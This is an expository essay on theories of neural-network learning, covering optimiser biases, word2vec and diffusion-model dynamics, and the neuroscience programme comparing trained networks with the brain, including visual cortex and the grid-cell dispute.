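In another experiment, the networks saw the digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some ability on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help. These results show that people can't infer such properties from the architecture, data and objective alone. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo makes fewer wasteful movements and so uses up less of the network's capacity. Their explanation is plausible, but they call their examples closer to thought experiments, and it remains unproven that the compact representations caused the better memory.

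People can also build a chosen bias into an optimiser. For example, multiplying each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size makes small weights hardly move, and training then tends to leave many of them near zero. Pascanu and colleagues point out that rewriting how the network uses its weights, which is an architectural change, could have the same effect. So whether a bias belongs to the learning rule or the architecture is partly a matter of how people choose to describe it. They think changing the optimiser is often more convenient, especially for fine-tuning a model whose architecture is already fixed.

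They also conclude that a network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent can't find, because every route to it crosses a region where the gradient vanishes. Poggio's argument from sparse compositionality, which concerns what an architecture can compute, doesn't rule this out.

### Solving word embeddings

Deep linear networks learn from idealised data, but closely related equations also describe word2vec, an algorithm people have used on real text. Word2vec was introduced in 2013 and produces word embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of words that appear near each other match more closely, and those of randomly paired words match less.

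Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with an approximation that is accurate when the weights are small. They also adjusted how much each pair of words counts. Training then amounts to minimising the total squared difference between $WW^\top$ and a table $M$, where $W$ holds the embeddings. Leaving out the adjustable weightings, the entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

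$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

with $P_{ij}$, $P_i$ and $P_j$ as in the derivation of the circle of months. From small starting weights, the model learns the strongest independent patterns in $M$ one at a time, each rising along the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. On Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns correspond to biography, government and geography. A model limited to 50 dimensions should end up with the features that a larger model has after learning its first 50.

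To check how much the approximations hurt performance, the researchers trained each version on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Method | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Solvable approximation | 65.1% |
| Strongest patterns of $M$, calculated directly | 66.3% |
| Strongest patterns of $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, calculated directly | 8.4% |

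The bottom row is the most informative. With an unlimited number of dimensions, the table of logarithms exactly minimises word2vec's objective. Someone who reasoned from the objective alone might therefore calculate that table, keep its strongest patterns, and predict a nearly useless set of embeddings. The two tables are similar for most pairs, but for words that never appear together the logarithm is minus infinity, while $M_{ij}$ is only −2. The logarithms therefore give rare pairs far too much weight. Real training starts near zero on a very flat loss surface and never gets close to the ideal solution. Karkada and colleagues predicted the embeddings well because they accounted for the starting point and the limited number of dimensions from the outset.

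The training data can explain the analogies. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen", although the training objective doesn't require this. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived the effect from a model of word statistics. Its key assumption is that a few nearly independent attributes, such as sex or royalty, control which words appear together. The model also explains why the analogy still works after researchers remove every word pair involved in it from the text.

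In their 2026 work on months and years, Karkada and colleagues also predicted how accurately a linear formula could read a year from the leading components of its embedding. They calculated that the squared error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components, and embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched this. But the theory gives each word one fixed position, while a language model adjusts its representation of a word to the context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When the surrounding text makes clear that it is a month, the circle of months in a language model becomes rounder from one layer to the next, which the theory does not explain.

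### Predicting individual images

All these results concern features or averages. The most detailed successful predictions so far are of single outputs from image generators called diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until an image is left. To train one, people add noise to real images and have the network estimate which way to change each pixel's value to remove the noise.

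For a finite set of training images, the best possible answer has an exact formula. If $\phi$ is the noisy image and $\varphi_i$ are the training images, the ideal direction is

$$\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha}\sum_i W_i\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\varphi_i - \phi\right)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases and $W_i$ is the probability that $\phi$ began as training image $i$. Every training image pulls on the noisy one in proportion to this probability. As the noisy image moves closer to one of them, the probability of that image rises and its pull strengthens, so the process ends at an exact copy. A model that met its objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new ones.

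Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this originality to two constraints in the architecture of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. One is locality, which means that the network computes the change to each pixel from only a patch around it. The other is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The network therefore has no information about the position of a pixel in the middle of an image.

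Kamb and Ganguli then derived the best possible answer under these constraints. The formula has the same form, but it now gives each pixel a separate estimate of which training patch its surroundings came from. That patch can be from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore end up matching patches from different images, and the result is a mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one black and one white. The finished image can be any in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. A white stripe two pixels wide across a black image is allowed, because six of the nine pixels in the patch around each stripe pixel are white. A stripe one pixel wide isn't, because only three would be white. The number of allowed images grows exponentially with image size, although the training set contains only two.

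To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the images that came out. They used two convolutional architectures, ResNets and UNets, and four sets of small images. Perfect agreement would give an $r^2$ of 1. The medians were:

| Images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
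| Objects and animals (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90, without equivariance |

The theory also predicts the networks' mistakes. The trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. In the late stages, each pixel depends only on a patch less than about five pixels across, so a sleeve can start to form in one part of the image regardless of how many there already are.

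Kamb and Ganguli also changed the architecture. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which provide information about position near the edges. When the researchers joined opposite edges instead, the digits looked more like texture, in both the trained network and the theory. On faces, the UNet did better than an equivariant network could. Eyes and mouths are usually in the same places, and the UNet could learn to use position because its receptive field reaches the edges of the image from any pixel. Dropping equivariance from the theory made it match the UNet better.

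The researchers measured how the patch size shrinks over time in the trained networks and put those sizes into the formula, so the prediction does not come entirely from the recipe. But the sizes add only one number for each moment of the process, and everything else follows from the objective, the two constraints and the training images. The researchers did not need to trace circuits or interpret features.

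Attention layers break the locality assumption because they let each part of an image draw on every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested their unmodified formula on a publicly available UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR10. The median $r^2$ fell to about 0.77 on 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. In many cases the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the theory's mosaic, often by separating it from a smoother background. The theory explains part of what such a network does, but not how it makes the whole image coherent.

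### A physics of learning

Kamb and Karkada are also among the authors of the April 2026 manifesto by Simon and colleagues, which presents such results as the beginnings of a general theory called "learning mechanics". The manifesto gives five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible:

| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Some cases have exact solutions | deep linear networks |
| Very large networks are simpler in some ways | lazy and rich training at infinite width |
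| Some measurements follow simple laws | curvature settling near $2/\eta$, and the scaling laws that relate loss to size and data |
| People can separate the effects of different settings | rules for adjusting the learning rate as networks get wider |
| Different systems often behave alike | different architectures producing nearly the same image from the same noise |

Learning mechanics aims to predict what typically happens, whereas older theories of machine learning mostly sought guarantees that hold even in the worst case. It deals with coarse quantities such as the loss, the curvature or the strength of a mode. Its clearest practical benefit so far is in choosing the learning rate. If engineers scale a network's settings according to the theory of rich training, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so they can find it on a small model and reuse it on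 a large one. The proof covers only infinitely wide networks, though, and researchers are still working out why the method works at ordinary widths.

Simon and colleagues extend their comparison with physics and biology to psychology, which stands for the study of a model's capabilities and personality. They hope that learning mechanics, which plays the role of physics, will show when common assumptions about circuits hold, such as that features are directions, and explain how circuits form during training. In return, people who study circuits can supply phenomena to explain, as they did with the circle of months. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Even a complete version might not reveal that Claude 3.5 Haiku connects Dallas to Austin through the intermediate step of Texas.

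Sceptics' more basic complaint is that the theory explains little about the most capable language models. The networks that people can solve mathematically are much simpler, and scaling laws, the best-known regularity in large models, came from experiments. No theory can yet reliably predict their exponents in advance. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories can be useful sooner, for example in choosing learning rates, designing better optimisers and tracing a model's output back to its training examples.

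Some sceptics think a theory of data is missing, because a theory that leaves out the structure of text can't explain what a language model learned from it. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. Kamb and Ganguli's results support them, because the same training images lead to copies, mosaics or coherent objects depending on the architecture.

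But the objection is serious, because theories that predict more have so far needed more of the data. The theory of linear networks needed only a few strengths, the theory of word embeddings needed a table with an entry for every pair of 10,000 words, and the diffusion formula, though short, uses every patch of every training image. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts that the formula agrees closely with trained networks, image by image, but calls for a simpler theory in which the data enter through a few parameters. For language, such a theory would need statistics that cover context as well as pairs of words. Simon and colleagues list finding these statistics among their ten open problems.

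## The three-component programme in neuroscience

A brain has no written training recipe. Richards and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2019 to explain brains through their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

Neuroscientists have traditionally described what single neurons respond to and then tried to build a theory of the circuit from those descriptions. This works for small circuits and for cells whose responses are easy to describe, such as the simple cells of V1, but it stalls in large circuits. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe neurons in the parietal and prefrontal cortex that respond to several experimental variables and their combinations, and whose responses can change in puzzling ways within a single trial. Labelling millions of such cells would be hard and wouldn't explain much.

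Richards and colleagues claim that there may be a compact account of why these responses emerge, though they don't promise a compact model of the responses themselves. This applies Lillicrap and Kording's argument about trained networks to brains. Someone with this account still couldn't write down how a given neuron responds to a picture of a balloon, but they could train a network with the same components and check whether it develops units like that neuron.

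A brain may well have more than one objective. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that brains optimise many cost functions, which differ between areas and change during development. Richards and colleagues narrow the search for objectives by considering only tasks that a species evolved to do, since no learner does well at everything.

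They also argue that the genome limits how much information can be inherited. Listing every connection in the human cortex would take roughly 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome contains, so the inherited instructions must be brief. But learning need not supply the rest, because a short rule for growing connections can also produce elaborate wiring without experience.

### Which way is uphill

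A learning rule has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out how each connection should change to improve the performance of the whole network. Let $F$ be an objective that learning should raise, $\nabla F$ the list of its slopes, one per connection, and $\Delta W$ the list of changes to the connections. If the changes are small,

$$\Delta F \approx \Delta W^{\top}\nabla F$$

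In other words, multiply each change by its slope and add up the results. With two connections whose slopes are 3 and 4, these four changes are all the same size but have very different effects:

| Change to the two connections | Effect on $F$ |
|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08), straight up the gradient | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 |
| (0.10, 0) | 0.30 |
| (0.08, −0.06) | 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 |
| (0, −0.10) | −0.40 |

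A small change raises $F$ only if it points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient. A brain that improves by small steps must therefore move at least partly up the gradient, even if it never calculates the gradient. Richards and colleagues use this to treat rival learning rules as estimates of the gradient. These estimates can err through bias (pointing the wrong way on average) or variance (scattering widely around the average).

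Backpropagation has neither bias nor variance, apart from the noise of using a few examples at a time. But neuroscientists consider exact backpropagation unrealistic because, as Yang and Wang explain, each connection would need precise information about the strengths of connections further along. Weight perturbation needs no such information. It tries a small random change to every connection and keeps it if performance improves. Its updates point the right way on average, but with enormous variance. In a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights, a typical random step gains about one ten-thousandth as much as a step of the same length up the gradient. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, which gives it much less variance than weight perturbation but some bias.

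One objection is that plasticity in the brain may not follow the gradient of any objective. Suppose one connection grows in proportion to the strength of a second, while the second shrinks in proportion to the strength of the first. The pair of strengths then moves in a circle and returns to its starting point, so no objective can have risen all the way round. Some real plasticity could be like this. The formula still applies whenever an animal improves at a task by small steps, but this is a rather weak reply. The formula would fit almost any learning rule that works, so a fit doesn't reveal which objective the brain has or whether it has any machinery for estimating gradients.

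### What practice with gratings should change

More specific predictions make better tests. Richards and colleagues give the example of an animal that learns to distinguish striped patterns (gratings) with slightly different tilts. If it learns by gradient descent through the whole visual hierarchy, its neurons' tuning should change most in the highest visual area.

The two-weight model from the previous section shows why. Let $a$ be the weight of the lower stage and $b$ that of the higher one. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other. An adult animal already has good detectors for orientation but has never used them for this task, so suppose that $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, with a target of 1 for their product. At first only $b$ changes. By the end, $a$ has risen to about 1.27 and $b$ to about 0.79, so the higher stage has changed nearly three times as much. If both had started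 at the same small value, they would have changed equally. The prediction therefore depends on what the animal already knew as well as on its learning rule.

Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield describe a fuller model of the same task and compare it with other learning rules:

| Learning rule | What should change most |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | the most informative neurons, and higher stages more than lower ones |
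| Correlational Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together | the most active neurons |
| Contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares activity with and without the right answer | higher stages, by a wide margin |
| Predictive coding with negative feedback from above | lower stages |

The most active neurons prefer the tilt of the grating. Neurons that prefer a somewhat different tilt are the most informative, because their response changes steeply when the grating turns a little. According to Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, existing findings, including a sharper change in the tuning of informative neurons and earlier, larger changes in higher areas, fit gradient descent. But the prediction about the highest area doesn't distinguish gradient descent from contrastive Hebbian learning. They think that several observations of this kind could together narrow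 down the candidate algorithms without identifying the exact one.

### Networks that predict neurons

Most of the evidence for the programme comes from adult brains. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a trained network, fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activations, and test the formula on new images. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks built to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream, even though the networks' internal weights had not been fitted to brain recordings. Networks that labelled images better also tended to predict IT better. Later work, which *STSBench* summarises, matched early layers to V1 and later layers to V4 and IT, so the objective of recognising objects seemed to explain the whole ventral stream.

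By 2020 this looked less secure. The best networks could explain 60% of the variance in IT responses, but Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield note that networks much worse at labelling images explained only 5% less. In human brain scans, trained networks outperformed untrained ones by 5 to 10% in most visual regions. They add that the landmark studies used untrained networks, which people often forget. Some of the early evidence therefore seems to concern architecture more than training. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans and found that none, whatever its architecture or training, fully captured the higher-level representations of objects.

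Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which component matters. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 models in groups that differed in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers, a newer architecture built on attention layers, predicted brain responses about equally well. So did models with different objectives, such as learning from images alone or matching images to captions. The set of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. This result fits poorly with the programme, whose three components don't include training data.

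The objective does matter in some comparisons. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, so any difference between them came from the task. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as recognising objects, fitted V4 best. The 23 networks' tasks differed from each other more than learning from images alone differs from learning from captions, which may be why the objective mattered more here.

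### Whether better networks still fit better

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch and varied their size, architecture and data. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and with the mistakes that primates make in recognising objects. A score of 1 is the highest possible. With $\tilde C$ as the number of training operations divided by $10^{13}$, they fitted these curves:

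$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06}$$

The curves give roughly these scores:

| Training operations | Fit to neurons | Fit to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| $10^{18}$ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Each tenfold increase in computing closes about 31% of the remaining gap to the neural ceiling, which is only 0.48. The behavioural curve rises towards a perfect score, but each tenfold increase closes only 13% of the gap. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

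In their results, fully convolutional networks fit the brain fairly well before any training, while vision transformers need a lot of data to catch up. With enough training, all the architectures plateau at similar scores. Training with a self-supervised objective, which needs no labels, leads to the same plateau. Architecture and objective therefore mostly affect how quickly a network reaches it. The choice of training data matters too. Photographs of varied objects improve the fit far more than photographs of places, and handwritten digits hardly improve it. Training improves the fit least in V1 and most in IT, so an explanation from training is more plausible for IT than for V1.

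Other researchers have found that the most accurate networks are no longer the most brain-like. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session reports that recent networks with human-level accuracy predict IT no better than networks from a decade earlier. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) suggests that the newer networks reach high accuracy by methods the brain doesn't use, and that the earlier link between accuracy and fit to the brain mainly reflected general-purpose visual features. In November 2026, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* described a network trained one layer at a time to resemble successive visual areas. The network was much less accurate on ImageNet than one trained on labels. Classifiers built on its V2-like layer did better on unusual images, and matched human choices more closely, than classifiers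 built on its other layers.

*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence that scale does help. It studied decoding, in which a program works out from brain activity what a person saw. Larger vision models gave little benefit when the researchers used only the last layer, but decoding improved consistently with model size when they used the best intermediate layer. Some studies that found no benefit from scale may therefore have used the wrong layer. That can't easily explain Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau, because they chose a suitable layer for each brain area.

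Scale may also improve the match to the brain in some regions and not others. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that models come to resemble the sensory cortex early in training and the prefrontal cortex only after much more data. For language, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, already matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Predicting text more accurately after that point didn't improve the match.

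Even the size of the test images can change the result. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) examined the published finding that training makes networks less like V1. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide. When tested on images 224 pixels wide, a network trained by backpropagation fell in similarity to V1 from 0.053 to 0.023 over training. At 32 pixels, its score ended where it had started. Networks trained by feedback alignment and predictive coding did lose some similarity at 32 pixels. Comparing learning rules only at the larger size would have mixed the effect of the rule with the effect of image size.

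### Many recipes, one fit

Just as many recipes can produce the edge detectors found in V1, many different models can do well in these wider comparisons. Conwell and colleagues found that models with clearly different internal representations predicted brain responses about equally well, and suspected that the usual fitting methods are too flexible. Reweighting thousands of units may produce a match from almost any competent network.

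To find what the successful networks have in common, Chen and Bonner (*Universal dimensions of visual representation*, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that all kinds of network learned. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly affected its similarity to the brain.

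This is the best evidence I know of that a good fit needn't mean a shared origin.

Brains and networks may resemble each other because natural images push any good visual system towards the same few dimensions. This would still explain the resemblance by how the systems came about, but it would cite the images and very general demands of vision rather than a particular objective or learning rule.

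One reply is that the tests have been too easy. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared AlexNet with a vision transformer. On natural photographs like those used for fitting, the two differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance, and each did better in some areas. On artificial images, the transformer did better in every area, by up to 25 points. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests models on several areas at once. Features become more complex along the visual hierarchy, so a good model of V1 shouldn't predict higher areas equally well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) checks which dimensions of the brain's response a model recovers, and finds that a high overall score can hide mismatches.

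Harder tests can rule out more recipes, but they don't remove every bias. *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, partly according to how simple they are, even when the features matter equally to the task. A comparison dominated by the strongly represented features could miss a difference in the computation.

### Recognising a learning rule by its traces

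Learning rules are especially hard to identify from adult brains. A 2020 study by Daniel Kunin and colleagues found that average responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of adult macaques weren't enough to distinguish many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture fixed. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues asked what neuroscientists would need to measure instead. The team studied artificial networks because it already knew how each one had learned.

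They trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules. Two were standard forms of gradient descent, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The others were feedback alignment and information alignment, which also adjusts the feedback connections. The networks varied in architecture, task, batch size and random seed. For each layer, they tracked summary statistics, such as averages and medians, of the weights, the activations and the way the layer's output responded to its input. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics.

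A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the learning rule correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier and 25% for guessing. The 99% figure may overstate the method's accuracy. Each layer counted as a separate example, so the test set had far more examples than there were networks, and layers from the same network may have appeared in both training and test data. More impressively, the random forest did nearly as well on architectures that weren't in its training data. It did worse when the new task was self-supervised, or when it was trained on large networks and tested on small ones.

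Real recordings are noisy and cover few cells. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues measured only some units, added noise, and asked the classifier to tell feedback alignment from information alignment, where guessing would score 50%:

| Measurement | All units, no noise | 0.003% of units, no noise | 0.003% of units, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 89% | 74% | 52% |
| Activations | 86% | 84% | 82% |
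| Response of output to input | 95% | 44% | 48% |

In the visual cortex, 0.003% would be several hundred neurons, a number laboratories can already record. Nayebi and colleagues recommend recording about that many at widely spaced times during learning, because measurements from one part of training were a poor guide to another.

The classifier would also be harder to apply to a brain, because it learned from labelled examples of four rules and would have to choose one of them even if the brain used a fifth. The difference in architecture would also be much larger than any in the study. The result shows that learning rules leave recognisable traces in artificial networks and gives neuroscientists a measurement to plan for, but it doesn't identify the brain's rule. Objectives are similarly hard to identify. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021) notes that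 researchers have struggled to test rigorously which proposed function, if any, a real circuit performs.

### Judging a programme by what it produces

Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield complain that the framework offers neuroscientists "only the scantiest roadmap". It calls for hypotheses about objectives, learning rules and architectures but gives few principles for choosing among them. They fear that, at worst, it would replace decades of knowledge about the brain with ordinary AI research. They prefer simplified networks that can be solved mathematically, such as deep linear networks, because these make specific predictions that experiments can refute.

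In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend the wider approach with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his account, a research programme has a core that its members don't test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do. Here the core is that neural networks, defined by their architectures, data, objectives and learning rules, are the best way to model the brain. When a particular network makes mistakes that people don't, the failure counts against a hypothesis in the belt. Doerig and colleagues treat such failures as guides to further research rather than reasons to stop. Astronomers likewise kept Newton's laws when planets strayed from their predicted paths, and looked for an unseen planet.

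This could excuse any failure, so Lakatos required a programme to keep making new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. Doerig and colleagues give several examples. Researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire more strongly than any natural image did. Another team built a map of object shapes from a network's late layers and found that it described IT cells whose preferences nobody had been able to characterise.

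These successes show that trained networks are useful models of neurons, but not that the brain shares their objectives, learning rules or architectures. Any network that predicted the neurons well enough could have produced the same images. Work on recurrent connections, which let later activity feed back into earlier stages, is a better test of a component. Adding them improved the match to neural responses, especially for the later part of the response and for difficult images, as we would expect if recurrence shapes the brain's responses. The evidence from self-supervised learning is more ambiguous. Doerig and colleagues count it as progress that networks trained without labels match the brain as well as those trained with them, because infants don't learn from millions of labels. But if both kinds of network match equally well, we can't tell from the match which objective the brain has.

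## Grid cells: a disputed test

Vision is a poor test of whether a task explains a brain area, because so many training recipes lead to similar features. Navigation looked more promising. Some cells in the brain's navigation system fire in an unusual and very regular pattern, and in 2018 two teams reported that networks trained to navigate had developed similar units. If the task alone produced the pattern, that would be good reason to think the cells exist to perform that task, but neuroscientists have argued ever since about whether it did.

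### Keeping track of position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices share the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at one or several spots with no regular pattern.

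Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means working out one's position from one's own movements. For example, a person who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away.

A corridor with numbered steps shows why a repeating pattern might be useful. Suppose one module has three cells that fire in turn, each at every third step, and another has four cells that each fire at every fourth step. If steps and cells are both numbered from 0, step 7 activates cell 1 in the small module and cell 3 in the large one, and that pair doesn't recur until step 19. Seven cells can therefore distinguish 12 positions, which would take 12 place cells that each fire at one spot. Updating is also easy, because each module moves on to its next cell with every step forward.

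### The claim that the task produces the cells

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to path integrate. Each network received a simulated animal's velocity and had to output the animal's coordinates. It could keep a running estimate of position because its units' activity at one moment fed into their activity at the next. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others responded near walls or in bands, and all of these types also occur in the entorhinal cortex. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid-like units in a more complicated network trained to output the activity of simulated place cells.

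Neither match was very close. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, and while Banino's looked hexagonal, the units later turned out to score no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They kept the units' activations from going negative, since real firing rates can't be negative, and trained the network to reproduce place cells whose firing fields had a particular shape.

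### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how much of this came from the task. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks to path integrate in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide, and varied the other choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | four kinds of recurrent network |
| Function applied by each unit | sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or linear |
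| Learning rule | stochastic gradient descent, Adam or RMSProp |
| Target that the network had to output | coordinates, distance and angle, or one of three kinds of simulated place cell |
| Measure of error | one suited to each type of target |

They also varied the random seed, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

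A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like units.

The 10% figure probably overstates how often path-integrating networks develop grids, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids and used a lenient threshold. The more important result is that nearly all the convincing grids came from networks trained on one target, called a difference of softmaxes, in which each simulated place cell has an excited centre and a suppressed surround. Networks could learn to path integrate with any of the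 targets, but coordinates, distance and angle, and simple bell-shaped place cells didn't lead to grids.

Real place cells don't have this suppressed surround. Their firing fields also vary in width, and many cells fire at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the training targets of their best grid-forming networks in similar ways, the networks still path integrated accurately but no longer formed grids.

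### Why the shape of the target matters

A theory that Sorscher and colleagues had published three years earlier best explains this result. A network trained to output place-cell activity must reconstruct that activity from its hidden units. With a limited number of units, it does best to represent the strongest patterns in the target, much as a deep linear network learns the strongest modes in its data. If the place cells' firing fields cover the room evenly and all have the same shape, these patterns are waves across the floor.

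The shape of the place cells determines which waves are strongest. In a centre-surround target, a cell's activity at distance $d$ from its preferred spot is a difference of two bell curves (Gaussians):

$$p(d) = \alpha_E e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

The first curve is the excited centre, with height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$. The second is the wider, suppressed surround. If we ignore the walls, the strength of a wave with wavelength $2\pi/k$ is proportional to

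$$\left(\alpha_E\sigma_E^2 e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2 e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}\right)^2$$

With a centre 12 centimetres wide and a surround twice as wide, this gives the following strengths, scaled so that the uniform pattern has a strength of 1 for a single bell curve:

| Target | Uniform pattern | 1.6 m wave | 0.8 m wave | 0.4 m wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
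| Difference of curves with equal heights | 9.00 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Difference of curves with equal totals | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

For the first two targets, the strongest pattern is uniform across the room. Only the last target produces a strongest pattern with an intermediate wavelength, which a grid needs. That wavelength is about 0.78 metres, and doubling both widths would double it. The researcher's choice of width therefore sets the spacing of the grid, as Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed in their networks.

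The table also shows why a small discrepancy in the published work mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Sorscher's team had described the training target as a difference of two curves with equal heights, but had coded it as a difference of softmaxes, which gives the curves equal totals. Networks trained on the target as described didn't develop grids.

The target fixes the length of the waves but not their direction, so without a further constraint a unit can combine waves running in any directions, which usually gives an irregular pattern. Sorscher and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the problem, a small penalty on negative activations favours three equally strong waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. If each wave runs between −1 and 1, the sum of these three can reach 3 but never falls below −1.5, whereas the sum of two waves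 at right angles falls as low as −2.

The theory therefore predicts a different pattern for each combination of target and constraint:

| Simulated place cells | Can activations be negative? | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bell curves | yes | square lattice |
| Centre and surround | yes | irregular |
| Centre and surround | no | hexagonal lattice |

Sorscher and colleagues found all three patterns in each of three kinds of network, including a single-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration.

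The theory's account of square lattices is its weakest part, because the strongest pattern for bell curves is uniform. Sorscher and colleagues derive the squares from the next strongest waves, which run parallel to the walls in a small square box.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the sweep in November 2022. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, they mainly objected to the suggestion that the earlier work had involved undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already predicted the sweep's results. The theory predicts grids only when the target's correlations favour waves of the right length, so it would also predict thousands of networks without grids.

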